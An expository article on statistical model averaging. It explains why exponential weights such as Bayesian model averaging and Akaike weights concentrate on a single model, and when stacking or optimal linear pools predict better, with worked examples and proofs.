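# Why exponential model weights concentrate on one model, and when a convex combination predicts better

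## Two ways to weight forecasting models

Model averaging merges the predictions of several statistical models into one prediction, with a weight on each model. Forecasters use it when they have more than one plausible model of the same quantity and no decisive reason to keep only one. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warned in their widely used tutorial, *Bayesian model averaging*, that an analyst who selects one model and proceeds as if it had generated the data ends up over-confident.

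In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), Akaike weights and several related methods, the analyst scores each model separately and makes its weight proportional to the exponential of minus its score. In stacking and optimal linear pools, the analyst searches for the weights that make the mixture of models predict best. Exponential weights tend to concentrate on the single best model as data accumulate, even where a mixture would predict better. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, calls this a well-known drawback of all such weights and credits a 2002 note by Thomas Minka with raising it for BMA.

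### Eight forecasters and one quantity

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An analyst wants to predict the next value of y and has a model list of eight candidates. These are the normal distributions N(1,1), N(2,1) and so on up to N(8,1), each with standard deviation 1. The values really come from N(3.4,1), which the analyst does not know. None of the candidates has a parameter to estimate, so each makes the same forecast every time.

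Log loss measures how badly a forecast did, as minus the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. Its unit is the nat. Many papers use the log score, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed. If the next value is 2.6, N(3,1) gave it a density of 0.37 and has a loss of 1.00 nats, while N(4,1) gave it 0.15 and has a loss of 1.90. Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models* gives good reasons for using this measure. It is the only kind of scoring rule that is both proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises her expected loss by reporting what she believes, and local, meaning that the loss depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred.

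The expected log loss of a model has a floor, which is the loss that the true distribution itself would suffer. The excess over that floor is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p_t$ for the true density and $p_k$ for the density of model k,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t, p_k) = \mathrm{E}_{y \sim p_t}\big(\ln p_t(y) - \ln p_k(y)\big).$$

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, this equals half the squared distance between their centres. N(3,1) is therefore 0.08 nats from the truth, N(4,1) is 0.18, N(2,1) is 0.98 and N(8,1) is 10.58. N(3,1) is the best model on the list, meaning it has the lowest expected log loss.

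Statisticians classify these problems by how the true process relates to the list of models. Yao and colleagues take their definitions from earlier Bayesian work, chiefly Bernardo and Smith's. A problem is M-closed when the true process is one of the models on the list, although nobody knows which. It is M-open when the true process is not on the list and the analyst lacks the knowledge, time or computing power to write it down. M-complete is an intermediate case, in which the analyst could describe the true process but leaves it off the list for convenience. The problem of the eight normal distributions is M-open.

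Geweke and Amisano use three models of the United States economy that each predict the same seven quarterly series, including output, inflation and the Federal funds rate. One derives its forecasts from economic theory, another regresses each series on recent values of all seven, and the third explains the series with three common factors. They assume that none of the three models is literally true.

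Whatever the list, a convex combination of its forecasts has the form

$$p_w(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

Economists call this a linear pool, after the "opinion pool" that Stone described in 1961. The two conditions on the weights guarantee that the result is a probability density. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) cites a theorem that favours this way of merging densities over others. Suppose a forecaster has joint forecasts of inflation and output but cares only about inflation. She should get the same answer whether she merges the forecasts before or after extracting inflation from them. Under mild conditions, only a linear combination has that property.

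A convex combination mixes whole distributions rather than averaging their means. Weights of 0.6 on N(3,1) and 0.4 on N(4,1) give a density with the correct mean of 3.4, but a variance of 1.24 instead of 1. No weights on the eight candidates reproduce N(3.4,1) exactly.

### Scoring each model and exponentiating

Exponential weights have the general form

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\, e^{-\eta L_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, e^{-\eta L_j}},$$

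where $L_k$ is the score of model k (lower is better), $\pi_k$ is a weight that the analyst assigns before seeing data, and η is the learning rate, a factor that sets how sharply the weights respond to differences in score. In BMA, Akaike weights and pseudo-BMA the learning rate is 1; work on online prediction uses the same formula with other losses and other rates. What separates the three methods is the choice of $L_k$.

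In BMA the weight of a model is its posterior probability, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to it after the data y:

$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(M_k)\, p(y \mid M_k)}{\sum_{j} p(M_j)\, p(y \mid M_j)}, \qquad p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k.$$

The integral is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the data under the model, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters θ. If we write it as $e^{-L_k}$, with $L_k = -\ln p(y \mid M_k)$, Bayes' rule takes the form of the general formula.

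That score is also a forecasting record. By the chain rule of probability,

$$-\ln p(y \mid M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, M_k),$$

so the score is the model's accumulated log loss when it predicts each observation from the ones before it. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces the use of this identity at least to Philip Dawid's work on sequential prediction in 1984.

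The early terms of the sum are predictions based on almost no data, so they depend heavily on the prior, and they can decide the result. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that the data show to be somewhere between −1 and 1, under a normal prior with scale 10. Widening the prior to a scale of 100 or 1,000 barely affects the fitted model but divides its posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, give an example in which the prior changes which model is favored. They took 100 observations scattered around a sloping straight line and compared that line with a constant. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope, the log marginal likelihoods were −156.26 for the line and −158.82 for the constant, or odds of about 13 to 1 for the line. With a prior variance of 10,000, the line's log marginal likelihood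 fell to −160.81, and the odds became about 7 to 1 for the constant, the wrong model.

Akaike weights need no prior on the parameters. The analyst fits each model by maximum likelihood, that is, with the parameter values $\hat\theta_k$ that make the observed data most probable. The log loss on those same data is too flattering, because the fit has adapted to their accidents. Vassend calls the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on its training data the model's optimism. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) approximates it by the number of free parameters, $V_k$:

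$$\mathrm{AIC}_k = -2 \ln p(y \mid \hat\theta_k) + 2V_k.$$

Akaike weights use half the AIC as the score. *AIC model selection using Akaike weights* (Wagenmakers and Farrell, 2004) works through five hypothetical models with AIC values of 204, 202, 206, 206 and 214. Their weights are 0.224, 0.609, 0.082, 0.082 and 0.0015. Wagenmakers and Farrell interpret each weight as the probability that the model is the best of the five in KL divergence. On this reading, the second model is about 2.7 times as likely to be best as the first. Replacing the AIC with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which roughly approximates the marginal likelihood and penalizes parameters more heavily, gives the first model a weight of 0.644 and the second 0.307. The order of these two models reverses only because the score changed, since the exponentiation is the same.

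Pseudo-BMA estimates performance on new data directly, by leave-one-out prediction. The analyst removes observation i, fits the model to the remaining n − 1 observations, written $y_{-i}$, and records the log loss of the resulting forecast at $y_i$. The score is the sum of these losses over all observations. Computing it exactly requires n fits per model, so Yao and colleagues approximate it by reweighting the output of a single fit to all the data. For models fitted by maximum likelihood, the leave-one-out score and the AIC agree in large samples.

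| Weights | Score $L_k$ |
|---|---|
| BMA | $-\ln p(y \mid M_k)$ |
| Akaike weights | $-\ln p(y \mid \hat\theta_k) + V_k$ |
| BIC weights | $-\ln p(y \mid \hat\theta_k) + \tfrac{1}{2} V_k \ln n$ |
| Pseudo-BMA | $-\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$ |

Fong and Holmes showed exactly how BMA and pseudo-BMA are related. Suppose we leave out p observations at a time and average the log loss per held-out observation over all possible choices. The sum of these averages for every p from 1 to n equals minus the log marginal likelihood. BMA therefore counts predictions made from every possible amount of data, including none, whereas pseudo-BMA leaves out one observation at a time and so counts only predictions made from nearly all the data. This is why a vague prior damages BMA weights much more than pseudo-BMA weights.

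The eight normal forecasters have no parameters to fit, so these distinctions disappear and every score in the table is the sum of the log losses. If the first three values are 2.6, 3.2 and 4.4, the accumulated loss is 3.84 for N(3,1) and 4.14 for N(4,1). With equal prior weights, N(3,1) receives a weight of 0.54, N(4,1) 0.40, N(2,1) 0.04 and N(5,1) 0.01, and the other four receive almost no weight.

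### Choosing weights for the mixture

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed using methods' predictions on held-out data to learn how to combine them. Each time an analyst leaves out one point and trains all the methods on the rest, she gets a set of guesses together with the right answer, and these pairs form a new data set from which to learn the combination. Analysts had been using held-out data only to estimate each method's error and keep the method with the lowest. Wolpert called this strategy "winner-takes-all" and objected that it ignored other information in the held-out predictions.

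In 1996 Leo Breiman developed the idea for regression, where each model supplies a single number as its prediction. With $\hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)$ for the prediction of $y_i$ by model k fitted without observation i, the weights minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(y_i - \sum_{k} w_k \hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)\Big)^2,$$

usually under the condition that they are non-negative and often also that they sum to one. Squared error looks only at the mean of the mixture, which is a weakness when the aim is a probability forecast. If the observations average 3.4, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on N(3,1) and N(4,1) achieve the minimum, and so do weights of about 0.66 and 0.34 on N(1,1) and N(8,1). The second mixture has two humps, with very little probability near 3.4 or anywhere else between them.

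Yao and colleagues therefore replaced squared error with log loss and single numbers with whole predictive distributions. Their stacking weights solve

$$\min_{w}\; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k} w_k = 1.$$

The inputs are the same leave-one-out densities that pseudo-BMA uses. Both methods use them because densities from a fit to all the data would make the most flexible models look better than they are and give them too much weight. The objective is convex in the weights, so a standard optimiser can find the global minimum.

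Economists arrived at nearly the same rule for time series. Hall and Mitchell proposed in 2007 to choose the weights of a linear pool by maximising its past log score, and Geweke and Amisano developed the theory of these optimal pools. The objective is the same as in stacking, except that the inputs are one-step-ahead densities. Each density uses only the data available at the time, so a forecaster can recompute the weights every quarter.

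On the three values 2.6, 3.2 and 4.4, stacking with log loss gives N(3,1) a weight of 0.69, N(4,1) a weight of 0.31, and the other six models weights of exactly zero. The exponential weights for the same data also define a convex combination, so the two forecasts are fairly close early on.

### Average loss and the loss of the average

The difference lies in what the weights minimise. Exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 are themselves the solution of an optimisation problem, which Vassend sets beside that of stacking. They minimise

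$$\sum_{k} w_k L_k + \sum_{k} w_k \ln \frac{w_k}{\pi_k}.$$

The first sum is the weighted average of the models' separate losses, and the second is a KL divergence that penalises moving away from the prior weights. Stacking puts the logarithm outside the sum over models, so it minimises the loss of the averaged forecast. The average of the losses depends on each model only through its total loss, while the loss of the averaged forecast also depends on which observations each model predicted well and whether the other models predicted them well too.

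An example in the documentation of Stan, a software package for Bayesian statistics, isolates this difference. It compares four regressions that predict the energy content of primate milk from 17 observations. The model with two predictors, brain composition and body mass, receives a weight of 0.96 under an exponential rule whose score is related to the AIC, and 0.99 under stacking. The example then adds nine exact copies of another of the four models, which has no predictors. Each copy receives some weight under the exponential rule, so the leading model's weight drops to 0.85, but it stays at 0.99 under stacking because the copies don't change the set of predictions a mixture can make.

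An analyst who wants to know which candidate model is most credible, and how sure to be of it, should look at posterior probabilities or an approximation to them. An analyst who wants the best forecast the models can give should choose weights that optimise the forecast. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) likewise distinguishes model averaging, which gives model probabilities, from forecast combination, which seeks an optimal forecast. *ELISA* (2026) describes a toolkit for X-ray and gamma-ray spectra that provides the quantities needed for both BMA and stacking, and suggests stacking when predictive accuracy is the main goal. Other work uses the terms more loosely. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), a study of extreme events, computes pseudo-BMA weights, a stabilised version of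 them and stacking weights, and treats all three as variants of BMA.

BMA is guaranteed to predict optimally on average if the true model and its parameters are drawn from the analyst's prior, which implies that the true model is one of the candidates. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend BMA for M-closed problems and stacking for M-open ones.

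## Minka's argument that Bayesian averaging is soft model selection

Machine-learning researchers took up the difference between BMA and the best mixture after Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, published experiments between 1997 and 2000 in which BMA did worse than much cruder methods. He worked with classifiers, which are models that assign each case to one of several classes, such as patients with and without a disease. BMA's failures surprised him because it was in theory the optimal method for the task.

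### Domingos's experiments

The cruder method was usually bagging. An analyst with n training cases draws n of them at random with replacement, trains a model on that sample, and repeats this perhaps 25 times. The models then vote on each new case with equal weights. Bagging might have succeeded because an equal vote among good models approximates BMA. Domingos tested this explanation on 26 data sets in *Why Does Bagging Work?* (1997) by keeping the bagged models but weighting their votes by posterior probability.

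In one version of the test, he assumed that noise corrupts the class of each case with probability ε. A model that makes $m_k$ mistakes on n training cases then has the likelihood $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-m_k}\,\varepsilon^{m_k}$. With equal prior weights, its posterior weight is

$$w_k \propto e^{-\eta\, m_k}, \qquad \eta = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

These are exponential weights in which the loss is the number of mistakes. If ε is 0.2, the learning rate is 1.39, and every extra mistake divides a model's weight by four.

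Weighting the models by their posterior probabilities made the equal vote worse on a large majority of the data sets, 19 of the 26 in one comparison, and the results were similar with 10, 50 and 100 models. The weights should have improved the vote if it were only a rough version of BMA. Domingos then trained a single set of rules to imitate the bagged vote. On average it kept about 60% of bagging's improvement, and it was typically two to six times as complex as the rules the same program learned directly from the data. He concluded that bagging works at least partly because a vote can express more complicated rules than the learning program would otherwise choose.

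Domingos (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, had already found that BMA gave very unequal posterior weights to models whose accuracy differed by little, and that often all but one had no influence. In two of his four applications, one of which was finding rules for trading foreign currency, he averaged over every possible rule of a given kind. The result was typically the same as using the single best rule, even though the data were very noisy and the samples small or medium-sized.

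Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, compared BMA with bagging and with partitioning, which trains each model on a different part of the data. BMA had consistently higher error rates than either. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, reproduce his accuracies for 26 data sets. Average accuracy was 78.68% for bagging, 76.89% for a single model and 76.55% for BMA. Bagging was more accurate than BMA on 19 data sets, less accurate on five and tied on two. The averages differ by only about two percentage points, but a method that is optimal in theory should not be less accurate than a single model.

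Domingos blamed overfitting, meaning that BMA relied too heavily on whichever model happened to fit the training data best. Monteith and colleagues illustrate how quickly this reliance grows. If the analyst estimates each classifier's noise rate from its own errors, a classifier that gets 95 of 100 cases right receives 17 times the weight of one that gets 94 right. With the same accuracies on 1,000 cases, the ratio would be about two trillion.

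### One hypothesis behind all the data

Minka (2002) replied in a two-page note, *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, that these results were not surprising. He thought BMA's only flaw was "the belief that it is an algorithm for model combination". Vassend and others cite the note under 2002 because its PDF is dated 13 December 2002, but it is older. Microsoft Research's page for the note dates it 6 July 2000, and Minka's own list, *Papers by Tom Minka*, also puts it under 2000.

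Minka's argument starts from what Bayes' rule takes for granted. For models with no parameters to fit, BMA and a convex combination give the following probabilities to a whole series of n independent observations:

$$\text{BMA:}\quad \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_k(y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Combination:}\quad \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(y_i).$$

The BMA formula describes a process that picks one model at the start and uses it to generate every observation, while the formula for the combination describes a process that picks a model again for each observation. The two formulas agree when n is 1 and the weights are the same, but they represent very different assumptions about a long series.

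If one hypothesis on the list generated all the data, an analyst spreads her weight over several only because she cannot yet tell which one it was. More data make the hypotheses easier to tell apart, so her weight should move to one of them. Minka compares this to estimating the mean of a normal distribution, where the posterior narrows around the sample mean as the sample grows. He calls BMA a method for "soft model selection" because the averaging lasts only until there are enough data to select one model.

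His example has three overlapping circles in a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and to class "x" otherwise. Each of the three hypotheses on the list uses only one circle, assigning "o" to points inside it and "x" to points outside, so none of them is true.

An equal vote classifies every point correctly because at most one of the three hypotheses is wrong at any point. If a point lies inside exactly one circle, its label is "x", and only that circle's hypothesis misclassifies it. If it lies inside exactly two, its label is "o", and only the third circle's hypothesis misclassifies it. If it lies inside all three or none, every hypothesis is correct.

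BMA shifts posterior weight away from an equal vote and toward the topmost circle, because the circles are not placed quite symmetrically and that one matches the true classes slightly better than the others. A weighted vote of the three hypotheses stays perfect as long as each has less than half the weight, because any two can still outvote the third. Once one has more than half, it determines every prediction, and the average makes the same mistakes it does. This can happen very early. With a noise rate of 0.2 in the formula above, a lead of one mistake is enough, since hypotheses that have made two, three and three mistakes get weights of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. In Minka's plot for training sets of up to 100 points, BMA's accuracy on a fixed set of test points got worse as the training set grew.

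The size of the difference between the hypotheses affects only how long this takes. Minka gives the case of one hypothesis that errs 20% of the time and another that errs 19.99% of the time. With enough data, the second still ends up with all the weight. With the same noise rate of 0.2, that difference adds an average of 0.00014 nats per observation to the log odds. The expected log odds would correspond to odds of 100 to 1 after about 33,000 observations, although chance could favour the wrong hypothesis for much longer. Once the weight has concentrated, the analyst has lost the benefit of the vote in exchange for one fewer error per 10,000 cases.

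The conclusion about accuracy under voting also holds for log loss under a convex combination. Suppose each of the three hypotheses is wrong on 20% of the points and gives probability 0.8 to the class it predicts. Alone, each has an expected log loss of 0.50 nats. An equal mixture gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on the 40% of points where all three agree and 0.6 on the rest, so its expected log loss is 0.40 nats.

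Domingos's and Minka's explanations differ on what should happen as data accumulate. Overfitting normally becomes less serious, whereas the problem in the circle example gets worse. Average accuracies on 26 data sets of fixed size cannot show which explanation is right, and Minka wrote only that a mismatch between the hypotheses and the truth "may be to blame" for Domingos's results. In *Why Averaging Classifiers Can Protect Against Overfitting*, Freund and colleagues showed that predictions averaged with exponential weights are much more stable than those of the single best hypothesis, which is evidence against a general claim of overfitting. But they compared averaging only with selection, and exponential weights can be more stable than selection and still do worse than an equal vote.

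In *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, Davidson and Fan used Minka's circles to defend averaging. They argue that when there are only a few data points, BMA gives the three circles roughly equal weights, which is best, whereas another method might use only some of the circles. They expected averaging to do well whenever the data leave the best model in doubt, and they tested this by assigning wrong classes to 20% of the training cases in five data sets. On all five, both of their averaging methods had lower error rates than bagging and boosting, which trains each new model mainly on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. But neither method used posterior probabilities as weights. One took an equal average over randomly built decision trees, and the other averaged over trees trained on simulated data sets. The experiment therefore supports averaging under heavy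 noise but provides little evidence about exponential weights.

### What was new in the note

Statisticians had studied how Bayes' rule behaves with a false model long before Minka. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined the set of parameter values on which the posterior concentrates, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but can contain several values when it is incorrect, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior keeps shifting among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much wider class of problems that the posterior concentrates near the distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A list of K models is a simple case, in which the unknown parameter is the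 model's index.

Geweke and Amisano write that the tendency of BMA to move onto a single model is "well known to Bayesian econometricians". Their remark does not show that econometricians knew this before Minka, because it came about a decade after his note and they cite a 2005 textbook for the underlying theorem. Domingos, however, had observed before the note, in his 1997 experiments, that BMA often uses only one model. Minka also credits Domingos with showing that combination works by enriching the set of hypotheses.

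Domingos had treated the unequal weights as a defect of BMA, but Minka showed that they follow from the question BMA is meant to answer. His example also shows that BMA can get better at finding the best hypothesis while its predictions get worse. Geweke and Amisano later gave the same explanation for why central banks and other institutions keep consulting several economic models after BMA has discarded all but one. Bayes' rule conditions on one of the models being true, and the decision makers at these institutions do not believe that any of them is.

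Vassend extends the point from BMA to all exponential weights. These weights minimise the sum of two terms, the average loss across the models and the divergence from the prior weights. The average loss grows with the number of observations, but the divergence cannot exceed ln K if the K models have equal prior weights. With enough data, only the average loss matters, and it is smallest when all the weight is on the model with the lowest loss.

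Akaike weights also tend to concentrate, even though an analyst can use them without supposing that any model on the list is true. This changes Minka's diagnosis somewhat. The assumption that one hypothesis generated all the data explains why Bayes' rule scores each model separately, but any rule that exponentiates separate model scores has the same tendency, whatever its justification.

### Enlarging the model list

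A defender of BMA can accept all of this and still say that nothing is wrong with Bayes' rule. It correctly identified the best of the three circles. The analyst wanted to know how to combine the circles, and she left every combination off her list. Minka himself recommended adding them. The analyst assumes that some linear combination of the hypotheses generated the data, chooses a prior density g(w) over its weights, and applies Bayes' rule to the weights:

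$$p(w \mid y) \;\propto\; g(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(y_i).$$

This posterior also concentrates as data accumulate, but on the best combination. Minka says that for the circles it converges to the equal vote. Waterhouse and colleagues had already put a prior on averaging weights in 1995, according to *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025).

Monteith and colleagues tested the idea on 50 data sets by applying Bayes' rule to 59,049 weightings of the same ten decision trees. Average accuracy was 83.93%, against 81.64% for BMA, 82.79% for bagging and 83.62% for boosting. Only the improvement over BMA was statistically significant. The averages make BMA look worse than it usually was, because two data sets account for about 70% of the average gap between BMA and bagging. BMA's accuracy was 31% against bagging's 60% on one of them, which was about yeast proteins, and 42% against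 54% on the other.

Mixing models is one way to enlarge a list, but often not the best. In *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, the statistician Andrew Gelman prefers continuous model expansion, in which the analyst builds one larger model that contains the separate candidates as special cases. In the example of the eight normal forecasters, mixing N(3,1) and N(4,1) with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 cuts the distance from the truth from 0.08 nats, for N(3,1) alone, to about 0.01, but no amount of data will remove the remaining distance. If the analyst instead replaces the eight candidates with a single model N(μ,1) and estimates μ from the data, the model includes the true distribution, and ordinary Bayesian inference will converge to it.

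The astronomer David Hogg, whose letter prompted Gelman's remarks, made a broader case for BMA. He agreed that no model in science is literally true, but argued that if the scientist's task is to explain or encode the data, averaging with Bayes' rule gives the best result. That is right for someone who has to choose among the models on the list, but not necessarily for someone who may also mix them, because a mixture can give a shorter encoding of the data than any of its members.

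Gelman worried mainly that posterior weights are sensitive to vague priors, and he warned that a larger model makes sense only if its parts fit together. He suggested that an analyst who mainly wants predictions might do better to optimise a measure of predictive error directly, as stacking does.

Enlarging the list also requires knowing what to add. An analyst who built all the candidates herself can look for a parameter that connects them. A central bank that receives density forecasts from three unrelated economic models has no such parameter, and a mixture may be the only larger model it can easily write down. The larger list will usually be M-open too, since there is seldom reason to believe that the economy behaves like a fixed mixture of three models. Bayes' rule will then select the best mixture, as it selected the best circle, but a better forecast may still lie outside the list.

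## Proofs about concentration: how fast it happens and what prevents it

Minka and Vassend explained why exponential weights concentrate on one model. How quickly this happens depends on the loss gap Δ, the difference in expected loss per observation between a model and the best model, and on how much chance affects the comparison.

### The log odds of two models

Take two models j and k with fixed forecasts, and let j be the better one. Dividing one weight by the other cancels the denominator that they share, so under log loss the log odds are

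$$\ln\frac{w_j}{w_k} = \ln\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_k} + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = \ln p_j(y_i) - \ln p_k(y_i).$$

Each $d_i$ is model k's extra loss on observation i, and its expected value is Δ. If the observations are independent draws from one process, the average of the $d_i$ approaches Δ by the law of large numbers, so the log odds grow like ηnΔ. The weight $w_k$ cannot exceed the ratio $w_k/w_j$, so it shrinks roughly like $e^{-\eta n\Delta}$. On a list of K models, this happens to every model except the best one, whose weight approaches 1 even if that model is false or predicts poorly.

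In the example of the normal forecasters, the truth is N(3.4,1) and the two leading models are N(3,1) and N(4,1). Their distances from the truth are 0.08 and 0.18 nats, so the gap is 0.10. On a value y, the log loss of N(4,1) minus that of N(3,1) is 3.5 − y. With equal prior weights and a learning rate of 1, the log odds in favour of N(3,1) are therefore $n(3.5 - \bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the sample mean. These log odds are normally distributed with mean 0.1n and standard deviation √n. N(4,1) leads whenever the sample mean exceeds 3.5, the midpoint of the two models' means.

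| n | Log odds, mean ± standard deviation | N(4,1) leads | N(4,1) has weight above 0.99 | N(3,1) has weight above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 ± 3.2 | 38% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 10 ± 10 | 16% | 7% | 71% |
| 400 | 40 ± 20 | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100 ± 32 | 0.08% | 0.05% | 99.9% |

The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so the better model eventually gets nearly all the weight. But the weights become extreme before they reliably favor the better model. After 100 observations, one of the two models has more than 99% of the weight in 78% of samples, and sometimes it is the worse one. The chance that the worse model has more than 99% of the weight rises to about 9% at 46 observations and then falls.

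If an analyst's list contained the true model, any given false model would rarely get nearly all the weight. When model j is true, the ratio $p_k(y)/p_j(y)$ has an expected value of 1, because that expectation is the integral of the density $p_k$. With equal prior weights, the expected odds in favour of the false model k therefore stay at 1 however many observations arrive. By Markov's inequality, the odds reach R with probability at most 1/R, so the false model could get more than 0.99 of the weight in at most about 1% of samples. This guarantee fails in the example because N(3,1) is not true.

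The result usually still holds when models learn their parameters from data and the observations are not independent, as in economics. Geweke and Amisano note that, under standard conditions, the difference between two models' accumulated log scores, divided by the number of periods, still converges to a constant. In their forecasts of the United States economy, the model with three common factors had an average loss 0.08 nats per quarter lower than the theory-based model. Over 179 quarters, this difference reduced the theory-based model's weight to about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The BMA weights fluctuated for roughly the first dozen quarters, and from the early 1970s onward the factor model had essentially all of the weight.

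Hong and Preston (2008), in *Bayesian Averaging, Prediction and Nonnested Model Selection*, worked out how large each part of the log odds is when the models have parameters to estimate. In BMA, with $V_j$ and $V_k$ for the numbers of parameters, the log odds have the form

$$\ln\frac{w_j}{w_k} = n\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{n}\,Z_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(V_k - V_j)\ln n + R_n.$$

Here σ measures how much the loss difference varies from one observation to the next, $Z_n$ is approximately a standard normal variable, and $R_n$ is a remainder that does not grow with n. In large samples nΔ outweighs the other terms, including the penalty for extra parameters, unless Δ is zero or very small. In that case the outcome depends on which of the other terms is largest.

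### A minimum at a corner

The variational form of exponential weights, which Vassend compares with stacking, gives a second proof. With the learning rate included, the weights minimise

$$F(w) = \sum_k w_k \ln\frac{w_k}{\pi_k} + \eta \sum_k w_k L_k.$$

To check this, let $w^*$ be the exponential weights and Z their denominator, $\sum_j \pi_j e^{-\eta L_j}$. Then $\ln w^*_k = \ln \pi_k - \eta L_k - \ln Z$, and substituting this into F gives

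$$F(w) = \mathrm{KL}(w, w^*) - \ln Z.$$

Z does not depend on w, and a KL divergence is zero only if its two distributions are the same, so $w^*$ is the only minimizer.

Now let b be the model with the lowest accumulated loss. Putting all the weight on b gives F the value $\ln(1/\pi_b) + \eta L_b$, and $w^*$ must do at least as well. Since the divergence from the prior weights cannot be negative,

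$$\sum_k w^*_k\,(L_k - L_b) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\pi_b}.$$

The right-hand side stays fixed as data accumulate. On the left, the difference in loss between each inferior model and b grows at a rate of Δ per observation, so the inferior model's weight must go to zero. This bound is much looser than the one from the log odds. For two models with equal prior weights and a 10-nat difference in loss, the bound on the worse model's weight is 0.07, while the actual weight is 0.00005.

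Its advantage is that it shows where the concentration comes from. The possible weights on K models form a simplex, a triangle when K is 3, and each corner puts all the weight on one model. The average of the models' losses is linear in the weights, and a linear function on a simplex always reaches its minimum at a corner. If N(4,1) has weight w and N(3,1) has the rest, their average distance from the truth is 0.08 + 0.10w, so any weight on N(4,1) increases the average. The mixture's own distance from the truth follows a curve that dips below the distances of both models, but exponential weights do not depend on that curve.

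Weights can concentrate even when the scores contain no chance variation. Yao and colleagues describe weights proportional to $\exp(-n\,\mathrm{KL}_k)$, which Li and Dunson proposed using with an estimate of each model's divergence from the truth. With the exact divergences for the eight normal forecasters, N(3,1) would have a weight of 0.73 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 50.

### How distant "eventually" can be

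The expected log odds reach ln R after about ln R/(ηΔ) observations. For the better model to lead in about 98% of samples, the mean of the log odds must be twice their standard deviation, which takes about 4σ²/Δ² observations. Halving the gap Δ doubles the first number and quadruples the second. The learning rate η does not affect the second number because it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation equally.

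With Minka's error rates of 20% and 19.99% and a noise rate of 0.2, 33,000 observations are far too few for a reliable choice, even though they bring the expected log odds to 4.6, or odds of 100 to 1. If the two hypotheses never err on the same case, as in his example of the circles, they disagree on 40% of cases, and each disagreement moves the log odds up or down by 1.39. After 33,000 observations the log odds have a standard deviation of 159. One hypothesis has more than 99% of the weight in about 98% of samples, but it is the worse one almost half the time. It takes 40 million observations for the better hypothesis to lead in 84% of samples, and 160 million for it to lead in 98%.

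These numbers depend on how often the hypotheses disagree as well as on the gap between their error rates. If the two hypotheses disagreed on only 1% of cases, one million observations would be enough for the better one to lead in 84% of samples. When models make similar predictions, chance affects their scores in mostly the same way, and this shared effect cancels when an analyst compares them.

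### Ties between distinct models

If two models are equally far from the truth and make different predictions, nΔ is zero and the chance term dominates. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, proved that the weights then concentrate on one model instead of settling at one half each.

Their simplest example is a fair coin and two false models, one of which gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. After x heads in n tosses, the posterior odds of the first model against the second are

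$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{2x-n}.$$

Both models have a weight above 0.01 only if the number of heads is within five of n/2. This range does not widen as n grows, but the typical deviation from n/2 grows like √n, so the probability of falling within the range drops from 27% after 1,000 tosses to 9% after 10,000 and under 1% after a million. In a very large data set, one model therefore almost always has nearly all the weight, and it is equally likely to be either model.

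An exact tie would be a rare coincidence, but near ties behave similarly for a long time. Yang and Zhu replaced the probability of 0.4 with 0.42, which makes the first model slightly better than the second. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of this stays above 1% for sample sizes from 36 to 11,611. This happens only when the two models err in opposite directions. If their probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.42, the weight concentrates on the second model without such reversals.

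Yang and Zhu wanted to explain a problem in phylogenetics, the study of how species are related by descent. Biologists use BMA-style posterior probabilities to compare possible family trees, and these probabilities are often implausibly high. The first such calculation gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in their DNA. Biologists can also find overwhelming support for conflicting trees when they change the evolutionary model or the sample of species.

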